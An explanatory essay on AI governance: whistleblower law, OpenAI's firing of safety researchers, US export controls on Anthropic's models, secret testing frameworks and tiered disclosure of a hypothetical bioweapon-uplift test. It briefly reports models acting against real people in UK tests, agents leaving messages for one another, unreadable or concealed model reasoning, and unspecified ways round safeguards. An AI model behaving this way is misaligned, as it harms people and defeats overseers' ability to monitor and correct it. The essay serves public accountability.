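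The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would protect warnings about substantial and specific dangers, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. Senators offered that version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that in July the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill. Chuck Grassley, the whistleblower bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending in early November.

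### The researchers OpenAI fired

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to persuade AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He discussed a proposal for this with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

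On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. They and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information.

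OpenAI says it fired the researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

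Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

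Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing secrets or violating someone's privacy, and it has good reason to keep model designs from its rivals. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics could give the same explanation. The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, and the company said it strongly agreed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi thinks this reply proves little, because OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it did.

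Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 may not protect what they told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority. The law could protect warnings they gave to OpenAI's executives. If a researcher sued and showed that such a warning had contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. A small increase in fear can make it much less likely that anyone reports a problem. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will is 65 percent. If a public firing halves each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of any report falls to 40 percent.

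Clearer rules would help employees who want to follow them. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic did something like this when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told its own employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. A rule like that still keeps some information from METR, but employees can tell in advance what they may discuss.

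### When an employee is wrong

Employees often see only part of a problem. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the company to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running, and the first 737 MAX crash came four months later. Pierson was right to worry about the factory, but official investigators mainly blamed the MCAS software, which he hadn't warned about. A regulator that relied on his report alone might have inspected the factory and missed the software, so such reports are better used as a reason to start asking questions.

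Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. The SEC received about 24,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI agency would have far fewer potential sources. If 1 percent of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees sent a mistaken report each year, the agency would have 40 to read, less than one a week. SB 53 protects people who reasonably believe what they report, so those who make an honest mistake needn't lose their jobs.

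A more serious worry is that an employee might reveal how to break a model's safeguards or make a weapon. That is a good argument against protecting every leak to the press, but it has little force against reports to a few officials who can keep them secret. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature or other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to public safety and trade secrets. Employees who trust a confidential channel also have less reason to go to a journalist.

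### Whistleblowers in finance and aviation

Employees have exposed corporate frauds that auditors and regulators missed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

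Money seems to encourage people to report. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries, though the industries also differ in other ways. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in major cases. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers a reward, and with California's current fines, a reward might not persuade many people. Thirty percent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, a fifth of what the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025.

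Legal protection for whistleblowers can also fail in practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, puts much the same burden of proof on employers as SB 53. Yet *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) found that in the law's first three years, only 3.6 percent of whistleblowers won at the initial stage, and 6.5 percent of those who appealed won before an administrative judge. Many lost because officials read the law narrowly and decided it didn't cover the employee or the report. SB 53's short list of protected employees could cause the same problem.

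Aviation took a different approach after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

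An AI version of NASA's reporting system for pilots could collect reports from every developer's staff and warn the other companies about problems such as agents leaving messages for one another. Hiding who sent a report would be harder than it is for NASA, because thousands of pilots may fly the same route but only a dozen people may know about an internal model.

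## Should officials know, or everyone?

An employee who warns officials in confidence is trusting them to act. If they do nothing, the public may never learn about the warning. Test results and incident reports can also be shared confidentially, so a regulator can be fully informed while voters and legislators don't know what they contain.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated how many more crashes to expect if nobody fixed the software, but passengers kept boarding the planes without knowing that estimate. The House transportation committee made it public only in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. The agency may have had defensible reasons for letting the planes fly, but passengers could not ask for those reasons in time to decide whether to board.

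Voters need to be able to judge the regulator as well as the companies. Suppose an AI regulator reviews 20 models in a year, approves them all, and nothing goes wrong. A careful agency could produce that record, but so could one that approved every model without reading the evidence. To tell which kind of agency they have, people need to know what it tested, what changes it demanded and whether it overruled its own experts. Cohen and Suzor describe two ways for citizens to contest a decision: voting for the opposition, and using institutions such as courts and ombudsmen between elections. Both depend on someone outside the government knowing enough to object. Most voters won't read an agency's reports, but journalists, academics and opposition politicians will.

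### What California keeps confidential

The California Legislature exempted SB 53's incident reports and internal-risk summaries from the state's public records law, so officials can refuse a journalist who asks for them. California's constitution requires a law that limits access to give a reason, and SB 53's stated reason is that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to redact some paragraphs, but the exemption covers every filing in full, even one that contains nothing dangerous.

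Legislators also have limited access. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to them but don't have to. The internal-risk summaries aren't among the documents they may pass on, and the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The yearly reports that begin in 2027 will cover incidents and employees' warnings, but the law doesn't require any public total for the summaries. The summaries, which are the filings most likely to describe unreleased models, may therefore never reach anyone outside the Office.

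Anonymous totals are also of limited use when there are so few companies. If a report lists three incidents among half a dozen developers, a voter can't tell whether one company had all three. The law also doesn't require the Office to report how it responded to them.

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute sign secrecy agreements, which presumably make companies more willing to share unreleased models with them. The institute still published an embarrassing account of its own July tests, in which models acted against real people and organisations. So an agency can keep a company's secrets and be open about its own conduct.

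### Three weeks in June

The public learned much less about the US government's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

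The public had to piece together the reasons for the directive from leaks and from Anthropic. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters saw the letter and reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg also saw it, but reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's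 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

All of these reasons could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. A weak safeguard needs repair, a risk of espionage calls for checks on customers, and a careless company needs supervision.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June after talks with the company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) cites a second letter, obtained by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal. Customers got the models back without knowing how much safer they were, if at all. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to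 a small group of partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

Officials can act much faster informally. Congress could not have passed a law in three days, and if the officials were right about the danger, waiting might have been worse. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticises a government that imposes restrictions like these and then negotiates them away within weeks. It cites *Presidential Regulation*, in which the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that direct regulation by the president is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. Courts defer more to the president, especially on foreign affairs. The president also doesn't have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally makes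 agencies publish proposed rules and consider comments. The June order came from a department, not the president, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of that act.

Export-control experts told Reuters they weren't sure the department had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and the company generally doesn't export them. The department did not answer questions about this, and no court had to decide the issue because the two sides settled the dispute between themselves.

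### What the White House publishes

The White House has also kept its testing standards secret. When it finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models in early August, it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September it still hadn't published the framework, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CBS polling found that nearly two-thirds of Americans doubted government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI, and they can't use the framework to check whether they're right while it remains secret.

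It is harder to justify keeping the standards secret than keeping the results secret. Officials could publish which dangers they test for and what kind of result would worry them without publishing the exact test questions, which developers could use to train models to pass. Unless they do, nobody can tell whether they treat favoured and disliked companies alike. Anthropic had reason to care about this because it had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year over military uses of its models.

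Secrecy can also hurt smaller competitors. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the excluded companies were largely open-source developers, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

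President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has published little about its work. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House initially released no detailed information about the task force, and outsiders knew its charter from media reports (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). It has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to send Trump a report on subjects including AI risks, civil liberties and excessive regulation. The public has received short statements, such as the list of deadlines for companies that Reuters reported after a meeting on 3 December.

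The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a livestreamed meeting in April 2024 at which an earlier president's science council discussed its own report on AI. The new report could follow that precedent and be published, with a secret annex on weapons if it needs one.

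One of the task force's leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and ways round safeguards. The warnings would help officials, but defence and intelligence agencies tend not to share what they learn with the public. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have already urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to tell the public more, as its predecessor did.

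### Who decides what is secret?

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A new training method easily qualifies. Losing customers because they learned about a failed safety test is different from losing them to a rival who copied the company's work, though a company might cite that loss to claim the test result as a trade secret too.

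Congress faced a similar problem with pesticides, and in 1978 it opened most of the manufacturers' health and safety data to the public while protecting their manufacturing processes. Monsanto sued, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that such data could be a company's property, but that companies submitting data under the new rules had no right to expect secrecy. An AI law could likewise make a model's test scores public while protecting the company's training methods.

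SB 53 lets the company make the first decision about what to redact from the documents it publishes. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody has a specific duty to check the redactions. The Attorney General could sue over an unnecessary redaction, but would first have to suspect that it was unnecessary.

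Dangerous details are a stronger reason for secrecy, because a recipe for a pathogen can hurt people even if no company owns it. Some details stay dangerous much longer than others. A flaw in hospital software is mostly harmless once every user has installed the fix, while the recipe could remain a threat for decades.

Experts can disagree about which details are too dangerous to publish. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two research groups to leave the methods out of their papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Three months later, it reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, one by a vote of 12 to 6. The board may have been wrong either time, but neither the scientists nor an official made the decision alone, and outsiders could follow the argument.

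National security is the broadest reason for secrecy and the hardest to check. It can justify withholding which power stations a model could break into, or what officials know about an enemy's plans. But the people claiming it may be the ones whom disclosure would embarrass. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The air force refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, though no judge had read the report. When the report became public decades later, it contained no details of the secret equipment but showed that the air force had failed to make required changes to the engines. A later court found no fraud, since officials could honestly have thought the report sensitive. Still, a judge who read it could have given the widows the pages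 about the engines.

### A report about a biological weapon

Suppose a developer tests whether an internal model helps people without biology training plan how to produce a dangerous virus. With the safeguards off, 12 of 40 people produce a workable plan. With the safeguards on, 3 of another 40 do, including one who gets around the safeguards. Of 40 people with only a search engine, 2 succeed. The company keeps using the model, and the regulator allows it.

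| Part of the report | Public | Cleared legislators | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists and gives real help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The results: 12, 3 and 2 out of 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the regulator decided, and why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The way round the safeguards | In outline, after repair | In outline | Yes |
| The virus and the steps that people found hardest | No | If a decision depends on them | Yes |
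| The plans themselves | No | No | A few specialists |
| How the company trained the model | No | No | If needed |

People could use the facts in the first three rows to ask why the model is still in use, and nobody could make a virus from them. Citizens need roughly these facts to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as Dahl thought they should. The company's claims to secrecy are strongest for the last four rows.

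Even the headline carries some risk, because a terrorist could learn from it which model to try, or a spy which one to steal. If the model is already on sale, officials might delay publishing the headline until the safeguards improve. But a company can discuss the danger publicly without giving instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

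### Telling some people more than others

The table shows tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a basic account and smaller groups get more. Five Democratic senators asked for something like this in August 2026. They wanted an unclassified explanation of how the administration restricts AI models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. But whoever sorts the information could put embarrassing facts in the secret part.

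Publishing a specific reason for each redaction makes it harder to redact text without justification. Readers can assess a reason such as "the name of a program whose maker is still repairing a flaw," but not "trade secret" applied to 40 pages. An independent reviewer with access to the full text could also check a sample. If 20 of a company's 200 redactions are unjustified, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

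Legislators can examine secrets on the public's behalf if the government can't choose which of them may ask. *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) announced that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had used a legal power in July 2026 to demand information about exports of AI chips to China. Export-control law, which is also the basis for the June order against Anthropic, gives this power to the minority party's senior member as well as to the chair, so the president's party can't prevent a request. But the committee may publish what it receives only if the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest.

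Access to confidential information is of little use to a legislator who can't get expert help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate a secret surveillance programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the security rules kept him from consulting his staff. Without their own security-cleared technical staff, members of a committee on AI would have to rely on the officials they were supposed to check.

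Some information only needs to stay secret for a while. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw and then publish the details. AI incident reports could follow a similar rule, with an official having to justify any extension. Without a fixed date, a government can hold back a report until after an election. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but it didn't appear until July 2020, seven months after a general election. (Part of the delay came from having to form a new committee.)

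Citizens' assemblies could also receive confidential briefings, but if each member independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking, a leak from Dahl's body of a thousand people would be almost certain. With a panel of 25, the chance of a leak would still be 22 percent. Security checks would lower the risk, but they might exclude people with foreign relatives, debts or criminal records, and the panel would then no longer be a random sample of the public.

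Cohen and Suzor warn that an assembly's consensus can hide the exclusion of some people or views. Outsiders could normally expose this by examining the evidence, but not if it is secret. An assembly would probably do better with the public rows of the table. Its members don't need the name of the virus to decide whether 12 people in 40 is too many, though a cleared committee should confirm that the secret pages don't contradict the public ones.

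### Would people write less down?

If engineers and officials expect the public to read what they write, they may stop recording their doubts. An engineer who would have written "I think this model is hiding something" might say it to a colleague instead, and then even the regulator would never see it.

The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence on how publication affects candour. Most members of its interest-rate committee learned only in 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and the Fed then began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared how members spoke before and after the change. It found that less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably larger. But a company's staff can easily keep their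 views off the record by not putting them in an email, which committee members couldn't do because their meetings were taped.

Companies also avoid keeping records for reasons unrelated to public disclosure. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company for letting employees' chats delete automatically and for training staff to avoid certain words. Google had lawsuits and regulators to worry about, so a promise to keep its filings from the public would have done little to make it keep fuller records.

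The usual reply is to make the records compulsory, as with an airliner's flight recorder. A law could require developers to log test results, alarms and the name of whoever approved a model, and treat a missing log as a violation. SB 53 doesn't list records like these. This would work less well for opinions, because an inspector can't tell when an engineer has kept a doubt to herself. Drafts and internal arguments could therefore stay confidential for longer than results and decisions. In the virus example, the public might see the three results within 90 days and the engineers' arguments about them after five years.
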